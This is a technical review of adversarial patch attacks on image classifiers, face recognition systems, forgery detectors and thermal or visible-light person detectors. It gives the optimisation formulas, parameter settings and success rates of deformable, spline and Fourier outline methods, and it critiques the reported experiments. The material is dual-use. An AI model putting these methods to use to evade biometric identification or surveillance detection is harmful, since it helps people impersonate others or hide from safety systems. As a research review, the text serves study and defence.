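# Deformable adversarial patches: attacks on image classifiers, face recognition and forgery detectors

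## Adversarial patches, face recognition and forgery detection

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which an attacker can set every pixel to any colour to make a computer vision model give a wrong output for the whole image. The pattern can also work as a printed sticker placed in front of a camera. Researchers have built patches against models that classify objects, identify road signs and recognise faces. Most fixed the patch's outline beforehand, as a circle, a square or a pair of spectacles, and optimised only the colours inside it, called the texture. With a deformable patch, the attacker optimises the outline too.

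How much the shape adds, once two patches have the same size, is a question that experiments can answer. It is harder to know whether patch results carry over to face forgery detectors, the models that label a picture of a face as real or fake, because researchers have mostly attacked those with faint changes to the whole image. (The word "deformable" also turns up for patches on cloth that bends and for networks with "deformable convolution" layers, and neither has anything to do with an optimised outline.)

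### Faint noise and patches

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each of its classes. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier returns the wrong class. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces the standard way of finding such inputs to two groups who discovered it independently in 2013. Because a neural network is differentiable, an attacker who has its weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to push the output towards the error, and how strongly each change affects the output. The attacker shifts the pixels a little in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

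Most of the early work kept these changes too small to notice. Write x for the original image and δ for the change. A whole-image perturbation is then

x_adv = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attack may change every pixel by up to 8, so a pixel with the value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

A patch reverses the bargain. The formula, which Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, set beside the whole-image one, is

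x_adv = M⊙δ + (1−M)⊙x.

Here M is the mask, an array of the same size as the image that defines the patch's outline, with 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Pixels inside the patch take their values from δ, which holds the texture, and all other pixels keep their original values. In the first formula δ was added to the image, but here it replaces part of the image, and ε no longer limits it.

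Faint adversarial noise is hard to reproduce in the physical world. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face recognition model in every attempt by digitally altering the whole face, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning such a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the perturbation itself. A patch can use strong colours, which are more likely to survive a printer and a camera.

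The patch in its general form dates from the following year. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a single pattern that would work in any scene, and they looked for the patch p that maximises an average:

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

The class ŷ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The operator A pastes the patch into an image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and the average E runs over random images, locations and transformations. A pattern that scores well on this average cannot depend on one background or one position. In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" at 99%. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective, so the effect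 came from the optimised texture and not simply from the presence of a toaster.

### Patch area

Patch area is the share of the image's pixels that the patch covers. Many models take images of 224×224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. A 32×32 patch has 1,024 pixels, so it covers 2.04% of such an image.

Any claim about the effect of a patch's shape depends on its area, because larger patches are more effective. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) studied rotation, location and scale, and singled out scale as the factor that significantly influenced success. Chen, Li and colleagues, who introduced the deformable patch in *Shape Matters* (2022), treat this as obvious and limit the patch's area while its outline changes. Otherwise, an algorithm free to change the outline could improve the attack simply by enlarging the patch.

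Patch areas are comparable only between attacks with the same goal. Brown and colleagues note that a patch must be far larger to produce one chosen class on all images and at all positions than to produce any wrong label on a single image at a single position. They cite an attack of the second kind that fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel out of 1,024. The percentages must also refer to the same kind of image. Face models usually work on a crop, and a patch that covers 6% of the crop covers 1.5% of a photograph with four times the area.

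### What the attacker can see

How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks into four kinds in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and NIST's taxonomy still uses much the same four.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients exactly. Few outsiders have this access, but NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a model against the worst case. Chen and colleagues ran their comparisons in the white-box setting for a similar reason.

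A score-based attacker sees only the output probabilities, and can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different images and recording how the probabilities change. A decision-based attacker sees only the final label. The Boundary Attack, a decision-based method by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that already fools the model, however distorted it looks, and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. Both kinds of attack require repeated queries, although NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000.

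The fourth kind, the transfer attack, may need no queries. The attacker computes the adversarial image on a substitute model and tries it on the target, hoping that both models will misclassify it in the same way. Brown and colleagues used this attack when they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. *FACESEC*, an evaluation of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the target's architecture helps the attacker significantly more than knowing its training data.

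A high white-box success rate therefore shows that a weakness exists. Only the other three kinds of test provide evidence about whether an outsider with an internet connection could exploit it.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model makes the kind of error the attacker wants. Studies compute it in different ways.

Chen and colleagues define attack success rate as the classification error rate. An untargeted attack succeeds when the predicted label differs from the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model returns a class named in advance, and they chose the hardest target, the class the model had scored lowest. If a classifier already mislabels 20% of clean images and those images stay in the test, a patch that does nothing will score about 20%. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*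 (2019) avoids this by using only images that all three of its target models initially recognised correctly. In either case, the patch's effect is the difference between its result and that of a suitable control, such as the clean image or a patch of plain colour.

Thresholds can change the measured success rate just as much. In one of the 2016 eyeglass trials, the face recognition system ranked the actress Milla Jovovich as the most probable match for 87.87% of a man's photographs. When Sharif and colleagues also required the probability to clear a threshold, as a cautious operator might, the rate fell to 48.48%.

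### How a face recognition model compares faces

A face recognition system first finds the face and a few landmarks on it, often five, and uses them to rotate, scale and crop the picture to a standard pose. A network then turns the crop into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training has pushed photographs of one person towards similar vectors and photographs of different people apart. To compare two faces the system takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

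cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition models, describes the last step, in which the system accepts the pair as one person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Verification uses one comparison, as when a phone checks that the user is its owner, while identification compares a face with a whole gallery to find the best match.

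A similarity score means little without its threshold. The usual way to choose the threshold is to fix the false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), for example, uses 500 clean photographs to set this rate at 1% separately for each model.

A dodging attack pushes the similarity between two pictures of one person below the threshold, so that the system misses the match, while an impersonation attack pushes the similarity between pictures of two different people above it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), an adversarial sticker lowered the similarity between pictures of one volunteer from 0.91 to 0.27. For one pair of different people, a sticker raised the score from 0.03 to 0.41. Whether 0.41 is enough for a match depends on where the operator set the threshold. Impersonation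 is generally harder than dodging, because the attacker must reach one particular person's region of the vector space and not merely leave their own.

The founding experiment in this area used adversarial eyeglass frames and predates the 2017 patch. Sharif and colleagues optimised the colours of printed frames, with extra terms that favoured smooth patterns and printable inks. Three of the researchers then wore the frames in front of a camera, indoors and at a fixed distance. The frames covered about 6% of the aligned face image. In five of the six dodging trials, the model misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of the photographs.

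In the sixth trial, frames of the standard size fooled the model on none of the wearer's photographs. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the authors suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his dodging rate to 80%. Of the six impersonation trials, four succeeded in at least 87% of photographs and the other two in about 16%.

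These trials were small and tested closed-set classifiers, which were trained to pick one name from a fixed list of 10 or 143 people. Unlike the systems described above, these classifiers did not compare vectors, and the main reported figures used no threshold. Modern systems are usually open-set, meaning they must handle people who were not in their training data, and they compare vectors for that reason. The eyeglass percentages do not apply directly to these systems.

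### How a forgery detector works

Like a face recognition system, a forgery detector takes a picture of a face, but it determines whether a camera recorded the face or software made or altered it, rather than whose face it is. *Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2022) lists four types of forgery: swapping one person's face for another's, transferring an expression, editing an attribute such as hair or skin colour, and synthesising an entire face that belongs to no real person.

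*Deep Learning Technology for Face Forgery Detection* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual detection pipeline. Software locates, aligns and crops the face, a network extracts features, and a classifier labels the result as real or fake. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some examine pixels, where a swapped face may leave a seam where the forger blended it into the original picture, or one part of the face may not match another. Others examine frequencies, using a Fourier, cosine or wavelet transform to rewrite the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. Forged images tend to have abnormal fine patterns, partly because generators produce a full-sized face by enlarging small internal images. A third group uses both pixels and frequencies.

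A forgery detector has only two labels, real and fake, so dodging and impersonation are no longer distinct. An attacker usually wants a fake to pass as real, so the natural success rate is the share of previously caught fakes that the detector labels real after the attack. Detectors may also be less accurate than face recognition systems before any attack. According to Kong and colleagues, most learned detectors lose a good deal of accuracy on datasets or forgery methods that were not in their training data. The error rate on clean images is therefore an even more important control.

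Patches could plausibly fool forgery detectors, which have usable gradients like other neural networks. It is equally plausible that they would fail, because the traces of a forgery can be spread over the whole face and a patch leaves most of them untouched. The patch also adds a hard edge, which a detector may have learned to treat as a sign of tampering. Experiments are needed to determine whether patches work against these detectors.

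### Why the outline stayed fixed

The mask in the patch formula allows a patch of any shape, as Brown and colleagues noted. They tried a peace sign, but they chose that shape by hand as a disguise. Sharif and colleagues picked their eyeglass frames because a digital model was easy to get. Later face attacks also took their outlines from other objects. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that used fabric masks and medical bandages. For the bandages, the attackers optimised size and position.

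Defenders also had a reason to prefer simple shapes. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) restricts the attacker to a square "for simplicity" and states that the method can handle other shapes "so long as they are known in advance", though an attacker need not disclose the shape.

*IAP* (2025), a method for making patches hard to see, accepts any binary mask but still treats the mask as a fixed input.

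The outline of a patch is harder to optimise with gradients than its colours. Colours vary smoothly, so an attacker can use a gradient to find out whether a pixel should be slightly redder. A mask entry, however, is either 0 or 1. If the edge of the patch moves by a hundredth of a pixel, usually no entry changes, so the image stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the edge moves a little further, a pixel flips. Gradient descent cannot work with a function that is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between, so anyone who wants to optimise the outline must first find a smooth way to describe it.

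## How the outline of a patch can be optimised

An attack on a classifier raises a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. To optimise an outline with gradients, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each number that defines the outline, such as the radius r of a round patch. The radius affects the loss only through the mask M, so the chain rule of calculus gives

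∂L/∂r = Σ ∂L/∂M(C) · ∂M(C)/∂r,

where the sum runs over all pixels C. The term ∂L/∂M(C) causes no difficulty. If the mask value at a pixel rises slightly, the pixel's colour moves from the original image towards the patch, and the network's gradient gives the effect of that change. The obstacle is ∂M(C)/∂r, which is zero at almost every radius for a hard mask, one that holds only zeros and ones.

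An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to optimise the outline if the mask falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across the edge of the patch. An attacker without gradients can use a mask with a sharp edge, try many outlines and keep the ones that work best.

### Rays and triangles

Chen and colleagues smoothed the mask with their Deformable Patch Representation. The outline is a polygon around a fixed centre O, from which R rays run outwards at equal angles. Straight edges connect the ends of neighbouring rays. The directions of the rays never change, so the R lengths alone define the shape. Each pair of neighbouring rays, OA and OB, forms a triangle with the edge AB, so the patch consists of R triangles.

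To compute the mask value at a pixel C, the algorithm first finds the triangle in whose direction C lies. It then solves two linear equations to find D, the point where the line from O through C crosses the edge AB, and divides the distance |CO| by the distance |DO|. If the ratio is below 1, the pixel lies inside the patch, and if it is above 1, the pixel lies outside. A formula turns this ratio x into a mask value:

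Φ(x) = (tanh(λ(x − 1)) + 1) / 2, with λ = −100.

The function tanh increases smoothly from −1 to 1. Because λ is negative, Φ decreases from 1 well inside the patch to 0 well outside it, and equals 0.5 on the edge.

Suppose that O lies at (0, 0), A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 10). The edge AB is then the line x + y = 10. The line from O through the pixel (3, 3) meets the edge at (5, 5), so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. For any pixel (x, y) in this right-angled triangle, the ratio works out as x/|OA| + y/|OB|. The table gives the results for three pixels, before and after the ray OA grows from 10 to 12. (Two of them have fractional coordinates to put them very close to the edge.)

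| Pixel | Ratio, OA = 10 | Mask value | Ratio, OA = 12 | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| (4.95, 4.95) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| (5.05, 5.05) | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The last pixel starts just outside the patch and ends up inside it. A hard mask would also have registered a change this large, but the advantage of Φ is that it registers tiny changes too. If OA grows from 10 to 10.01, the mask value at (5.05, 5.05) rises from 0.119 to 0.130. This small rise reflects the nonzero ∂M(C)/∂r that was missing before, which lets the attacker calculate how lengthening the ray would affect the loss.

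The pixel at (3, 3) contributes practically nothing. The slope of Φ is −50 on the edge and about −21 at ratios of 0.99 and 1.01, but around −4 × 10⁻³³ at a ratio of 0.6, so only pixels in a thin band along the edge can influence the outline.

### How soft the edge should be

The width of that band depends on λ. Mask values are between 0.12 and 0.88 where the ratio is within 1/|λ| of 1. A round patch that covers 2% of a 224×224 image has a radius of about 18 pixels, so with λ = −100 the band extends 0.18 pixels on either side of the edge and contains about 40 pixels. It contains about 400 pixels with λ = −10 and about 8 with λ = −500.

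In their *Appendix*, Chen and colleagues tested five values of λ on three classifiers. They limited the patch area to 2% and counted any wrong label as a success. The table shows their success rates in per cent, beside the approximate number of pixels in the band for a round patch.

| λ | Pixels in the band | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 400 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 89.9 |
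| −50 | 80 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 94.9 |
| −100 | 40 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 97.6 |
| −300 | 13 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| −500 | 8 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 92.6 |

The band probably explains why both extremes do badly. At −10, the patch has a broad, half-transparent rim during optimisation, but the finished patch must have a hard edge, so the attacker is optimising a different image from the one the model will receive. At −500, the mask is almost the same as the final one, but only a few pixels guide the adjustment of all the rays.

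At each of the four values of λ other than −100, the deformable patch did worse on all three networks than every attack with a fixed outline in the main comparison. On ResNet-152, those fixed outlines scored between 88.3% and 91.3% at about the same area. The figures at −100 are identical to the main results, so Chen and colleagues apparently chose λ on the same images they used to compare the methods. A fixed circle has no λ to tune, so some of the deformable patch's advantage may come from the tuning rather than from its shape. An attacker who picked a different λ might have concluded that deforming the outline weakens the attack.

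Changing the sharpness of the edge during the optimisation might reduce the dependence on a single value. *Extremal Contours* (2025), a method for marking the part of an image on which a classifier relies, does this by following a cosine curve. It describes an outline by its distance from a centre, as Chen and colleagues do, but also moves the centre, which they kept fixed. In a patch attack, a soft edge at the start would let many pixels influence the outline, and a sharp edge at the end would match the finished patch. Because *Extremal Contours* is not an attack, it provides no evidence that this would raise success rates.

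### Outline and texture together

The complete attack of Chen and colleagues, the Deformable Adversarial Patch or DAPatch, optimises the outline and the texture in the same run. It starts with a circle of random noise and takes 100 steps. In each of the first 69, the algorithm builds the mask from the current ray lengths, pastes the patch into the image, runs the classifier and computes the gradient of the loss. It then updates the texture δ and the ray lengths r:

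δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L)

r ← r + γ · sign(∇L).

The upper line uses the gradient with respect to the colours of the image, and the lower line uses the gradient with respect to the ray lengths. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every colour value moves by the same amount α, which is 8 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, and every ray becomes longer or shorter by γ, which is 1. The algorithm also clips the colours to the valid range and keeps every ray at least 1 long.

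Chen and colleagues report that these updates enlarge the patch indefinitely if nothing restrains them. Their remedy is a penalty on the average value of the mask, which applies only while the patch is over its area limit. They print the loss as

L = L_adv, if the area is within the limit,

L = L_adv + β · mean(M), if it is not,

where L_adv measures the model's error and β sets the strength of the penalty.

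The printed signs cannot be right. Both updates above move in the direction that increases L, and longer rays increase mean(M), so adding β · mean(M) to L would push an oversized patch to grow further. The penalty works only if the attack increases L_adv − β · mean(M) or, equivalently, decreases −L_adv + β · mean(M). The experiments suggest that the code did one of these, because the average areas stayed below their limits and a larger β controlled the area better. Control was poor at β = 10, but once β was large, neither the area nor the success rate depended much on its exact value, and Chen and colleagues settled on 200.

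The main text and the appendix also differ on the background. The formula in the main text pastes each new version of the patch into the adversarial image from the previous step, while the algorithm in the appendix pastes it into the clean image. With the main text's formula, whenever the outline retreats, the pixels that the patch has just left would keep their old patch colours. The altered region would then be larger than the mask, and the reported areas would be too small. The appendix version avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for reproducing the attack.

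The step size for the rays is fairly coarse. When every ray of a round patch shrinks from 18 pixels to 17, the patch area drops from 2.03% of the image to 1.81%. This is probably one reason the finished patches are well below their area limits, averaging 1.70% on ResNet-152 under the 2% limit. DAPatch therefore uses somewhat less area than the fixed shapes it is compared with, which makes its results more impressive.

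At step 70 the algorithm sharpens the mask by rounding every value to 0 or 1. After that the outline stays fixed, and the remaining 30 steps adjust only the texture, now by a single brightness level at a time, to suit the hard edge. Chen and colleagues tested different times for the sharpening on MobileNet v2 and found that about 70% of the way through worked best. The timing made a large difference for small patches but little for large ones, as one would expect, since the edge makes up a greater share of a small patch.

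### What the rays can draw

The number of rays limits the detail of the outline. For patches covering about 0.5% of the image, increasing the number from 20 to 36 raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Increasing it to 120 brought little further improvement and more than doubled the running time, so Chen and colleagues used 36. The pixel grid may explain why the improvement levels off. A round patch of this size has a circumference of about 56 pixels, so 36 rays already place a corner about every 1.6 pixels, while 120 would place about two corners in each pixel.

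Each ray has one length, so it crosses the outline exactly once. However many rays are used, the patch must therefore be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point of the patch stays inside the patch. It can have spikes and deep notches, but it cannot be a ring, a horseshoe curled around the centre or two separate pieces.

Chen and colleagues loosen this restriction with a multi-anchor version, which gives each ray several lengths. Each length equals the previous one plus a margin:

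r⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁾ + e⁽ⁱ⁾.

A ray can then leave the patch and re-enter it further out. With three lengths per ray, the optimised patches had more intricate outlines, and some were hollow. The benefit was small. Under a limit of 1%, the success rate rose from 78.8% to 82.3% on ResNet-152 but fell from 80.9% to 80.2% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Star-shaped patches already seem to provide most of the benefit of optimising the outline against these classifiers.

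### Searching without gradients

DAPatch needs white-box access, or at least a substitute model whose gradients the attacker can compute. Other researchers designed their outlines for attackers who see only the model's scores. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied face recognition with near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark because they provide their own invisible light. Their patches are made of transparent ink that absorbs this light and leaves dark marks in the camera's image. The attacker can choose the marks' position and shape, but not their colour.

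The geometry is close to that of Chen and colleagues. Each patch has a centre (x, y) and n corners at equal angles, and corner j lies at

(x + l_j cos(2πj/n), y + l_j sin(2πj/n)).

The distances l_j correspond to the ray lengths. Xie and colleagues used four patches with eight corners each and kept every distance between 2 and 20 pixels, which limits the size of the patches without a penalty in the loss. They also let the centres move, so an attack consists of 40 numbers, 32 distances and 8 coordinates. They replaced the straight edges with a B-spline, a smooth curve in which four neighbouring corners determine the shape of each segment. The program fills the curve with a hard mask, then removes any part outside the permitted areas of skin, which exclude the eyes and mouth.

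With no gradient to follow, Xie and colleagues searched for good outlines by differential evolution. The method keeps a population of candidates, each of them a complete list of numbers describing an attack. In every round it builds new candidates from existing ones. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, give the rule for their own version, which combines three randomly chosen candidates S₁, S₂ and S₃:

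new candidate = S₃ + β(S₁ − S₂).

The weight β, unrelated to the penalty in DAPatch, was 0.6. If a distance is 14 in S₁, 8 in S₂ and 10 in S₃, the new value is 10 + 0.6 × (14 − 8) = 13.6. The algorithm clips the result to the permitted range and mixes some of the new numbers with those of an existing candidate, a step known as crossover. It then submits the resulting image to the model and keeps whichever of the old and new candidates fools the model better. As the differences between candidates shrink, the search automatically takes smaller steps.

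The search can require about 8,000 queries for one attack. Xie and colleagues maintained 40 candidates for up to 200 rounds, stopping as soon as one succeeded. By comparison, NIST gives 1,000 queries as a typical ceiling for recent query-based attacks. The method also needs the model's probabilities. If the attacker sees only the final label, nearly all candidates look equally bad until one happens to succeed, so there is no basis for choosing among them.

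### Points that move more freely

Wei and colleagues developed their outlines for a different target, the object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a confidence score. An attack hides a person if it pushes the score below the operator's threshold for a detection. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), the conference version of their work, aims to hide a pedestrian from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at once with a single patch. They cut the patch from aerogel, an insulating material that looks white to the ordinary camera and cold to the thermal one. Thermal cameras don't detect colour, so the outline was the one property they could use against both.

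They criticised the ray-based patches as too sharp and unnatural, and instead placed movable points directly on the outline. Each point has two coordinates, so it can move sideways as well as towards or away from the centre, whereas a ray can only change in length. A centripetal Catmull–Rom spline connects the points. It passes through every point, unlike a B-spline, which normally only passes near its control points, and it cannot form a loop or a sharp cusp between two neighbouring points.

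Letting the points move freely produced unusable shapes, with outlines that crossed themselves or extended beyond the person's body. Wei and colleagues therefore divided the area around the centre into equal sectors and confined each point to its own sector. The points must also stay outside a small inner circle and inside a box on the person's body. These rules remove much of the extra freedom. Straight lines connecting points that keep their order around a centre form a star-shaped polygon, and the spline departs from it only slightly. The result is smoother and easier to cut out with scissors than a ray-based patch, but neither can form a ring or a horseshoe.

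A candidate in this search has to fool two detectors. Wei and colleagues measured how far it lowered each detector's score towards the threshold, and ranked candidates by the smaller of the two values. When they used the sum instead, the search tended to concentrate on whichever detector was easier to fool, and the share of pedestrians hidden from both fell from 73.33% to 50.83%. In the later journal version, they added the coordinates of the patch's centre to the numbers that the search adjusts, so that the patch could also change position, which raised the share to 83.33%.

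### Fourier outlines

Since late 2025 a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University has been using gradients on outlines that need not be star-shaped. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, describe the outline as the path of a moving point. The position of the point at time t is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the horizontal and vertical coordinates:

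F(t) = Σ c_k e^(ikt), for k from −K to K and t from 0 to 2π.

Each term is a circular motion, and the coefficient c_k determines its size and starting angle. c₀ sets the centre, c₁ and c₋₁ together produce an ellipse, and the higher terms add increasingly fine detail. The point tracing the curve returns to its start after one full turn, so the curve always closes. The attacker optimises 2K + 1 complex coefficients, or twice as many real numbers. That makes 26 for K = 6 and 102 for K = 25, compared with more than 50,000 pixels in a 224×224 image.

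To turn the curve into a mask, Wang and colleagues compute the winding number of each pixel, which counts how often the curve travels anticlockwise around it. For a simple curve the winding number is 1 inside and 0 outside. The computer approximates it by sampling N points along the curve and averaging

((f − x₀)g′ − (g − y₀)f′) / ((f − x₀)² + (g − y₀)²)

over them. Here (x₀, y₀) is the pixel, (f, g) is a sample point, and (f′, g′) is the velocity of the curve there. For a circle of radius 10 around the pixel, for example, every sample point gives 100/100, and the average is 1. If the curve crosses itself, some regions can get values such as −1 or 2. The program takes the absolute value and cuts off anything above 1, so these regions also become part of the patch.

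Wang and colleagues describe the whole calculation as differentiable, but an exact winding number is a whole number and would have the same useless gradient as a hard mask. The useful gradient comes from the approximation. For a circle of radius r, the average at a pixel that lies at distance ρ from the centre, in a direction midway between two sample points, is

1 / (1 + (ρ/r)^N).

This falls smoothly from 1 inside the circle to 0 outside and passes 0.5 on the edge, much like Φ. With 200 sample points, it equals 0.88 at a ratio of 0.99 and 0.12 at 1.01, the same values that Φ gives with λ = −100. The number of sample points thus affects the sharpness of the edge much as λ does, and a choice between a soft edge and a sharp one is still needed.

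A Fourier outline can bend back on itself to form a horseshoe, but a single curve cannot form two separate pieces. More terms allow finer detail, which gives the outline more influence on a classifier. When Wang and colleagues optimised a plain silhouette for the class "ice bear", the model's confidence rose from 1.14% with K = 5 to 98.86% with K = 25. Without constraints, the optimisation also produces spikes that nobody could cut out cleanly. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise any higher coefficient that exceeds a quarter of the combined size of c₁ and c₋₁, and require this combined size to be at least twice that of all the higher terms together.

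Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, used the same outlines with K = 6 to hide people from thermal cameras. Their area penalty has consistent signs because they add the mask's average value to a loss that the algorithm decreases, so shrinking the patch lowers the loss. The penalty applies throughout the run and has no fixed limit, so the final area depends on how strongly they weight it. A fair comparison with a circle requires measuring the patch's final area and giving the circle the same area.

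### Free-form masks

An attack can also do without an outline. *PhysPatch* (2025), which targets driving systems built around multimodal language models, works directly with ∂L/∂M(C), the part of the gradient that posed no problem. For every pixel, the algorithm keeps a running total of the positive values of this gradient. The mask consists of the pixels whose totals exceed a threshold, which the algorithm raises step by step until the mask shrinks to a preset area.

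A free-form mask can take any shape, including rings and separate pieces, but nothing holds its pixels together, so the result may be scattered specks instead of a patch. Yong and colleagues object to this in earlier infrared attacks that also built their masks pixel by pixel and needed extra penalties to keep the pixels in one piece. Like DAPatch, the free-form method depends on gradients, which an attacker without white-box access would have to compute on a substitute model.

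### Conflicting comparisons

Researchers who compared these representations on object detectors reached opposite conclusions. In the journal version of the cross-modal patch, Wei and colleagues tested their splines against three other types of outline on YOLOv3. The splines hid 83.33% of pedestrians from both cameras, compared with 58.33% for a pixel-by-pixel mask, 56.67% for the ray-based outline of Chen and colleagues, and 30.83% for small blocks on a three-by-three grid. But Yong and colleagues, who attacked YOLOv3 using only thermal images, found the splines of Wei and colleagues largely ineffective.

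The confidence threshold may explain much of the disagreement. Yong and colleagues report that the success rate of earlier shape-based attacks can fall from over 90% to below 20% when the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.4. At the higher threshold, a patch succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence slightly. Wei and colleagues used 0.7 in their physical trials. Yong and colleagues plot the success rate over the whole range of thresholds, which is more informative than a single value.

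Neither comparison measures the effect of the outline alone. The 83.33% rate for the splines includes the benefit of moving the patch, and the rate for the outline alone was 73.33%. Yong and colleagues reproduced the rival methods with the largest area settings from the original papers, so the patches did not all have the same area. In both comparisons, the researchers' own method performed best.

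Yong and colleagues attribute the weakness of the splines to the lack of gradients, which forces a slow search through many candidates. That is plausible, but Wei and colleagues used a search because they assumed that a real attacker would not know the detector's internals. Under that assumption, a Fourier outline would also need a gradient-free search or a substitute model. Any difference in results between a white-box attack and a score-based one therefore reflects the attacker's access as well as the patch's shape.

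The ink, aerogel and Fourier patches each have a single fixed colour, so their effect comes from their position and outline. Wang and colleagues suggest optimising a Fourier outline and its colours together, but did not try it. DAPatch optimises both, so its success rate alone cannot show how much the outline contributed. Measuring this requires removing the texture and comparing the plain shape with a plain circle or square of the same area.

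## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, then restored the texture to see how much an optimised outline adds to a complete attack. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and 500 pictures of German traffic signs. The attacks had white-box access and 100 steps to build a new patch for each image. Because a patch's position also affects its success, they chose the positions at random and kept them fixed during the attack.

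Chen and colleagues tested seven ImageNet classifiers published between 2014 and 2021, so the figures describe an older generation of models. None of the seven made an error on the photographs before the attack, so Chen and colleagues must have kept only images that the classifiers labelled correctly. A perfect score would be implausible on an unfiltered sample, since Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchAttack* that ResNet-50, a common classifier, mislabelled 27.2% of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Because of this filtering, the errors in Chen and colleagues' main results are due to the patches.

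Chen and colleagues compared DAPatch with three earlier attacks. GAP is their name for the patch of Brown and colleagues, here computed for a single image. It maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. LaVAN, which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published in 2018, also raises the probability of the strongest wrong label. PS-GAN, from 2019, trains a generator network to turn an ordinary patch into an adversarial one. Chen and colleagues tested GAP and LaVAN with both square and circular patches. The circular GAP patch is the closest control for DAPatch, which starts from a circle and maximises the same loss but can also change shape.

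### Plain white patches

To test the outline alone, Chen and colleagues replaced the texture with plain white, so the algorithm could change only the lengths of the rays. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-152 then mislabelled. The last two columns give the average areas of the optimised outline and of its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it.

| Area limit | Circle | Square | Optimised outline | Convex hull | Area of outline | Area of hull |
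|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.371% | 0.880% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 0.776% | 2.102% |
| 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 1.618% | 4.110% |
| 3% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 2.449% | 5.745% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 4.251% | 8.271% |

At the 3% limit, the optimised outline fooled the classifier on 23.6% of the images, compared with 3.3% for the circle and 1.3% for the square, although it covered less area than either. Results were similar on two other networks, where the optimised outline fooled ViT-B/16 on 20.7% of images and MobileNet v2 on 25.8%, compared with 2.2% and 6.8% for the better of the two plain shapes.

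The circle and the square may be swapped in the white-patch table. A 16×16 square has 256 pixels, or 0.510% of a 224×224 image, and a circle with a radius of nine pixels has 253, or 0.504%. The table lists 0.510% for the circle and 0.504% for the square, and the same swap occurs at all the other limits. The tables for textured patches list the areas correctly, so either the areas or the success rates in the white-patch table must be in the wrong rows. The optimised outline's advantage stands because it beats both shapes by a wide margin, but these figures are not a reliable basis for comparing a plain circle with a plain square.

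Even the best white outline was much less effective than a textured patch. A textured circle covering 0.5% of the image fooled ResNet-152 on 44.8% of the images, while the optimised white outline fooled it on 27.2% with more than eight times the area.

### What the convex hull test rules out

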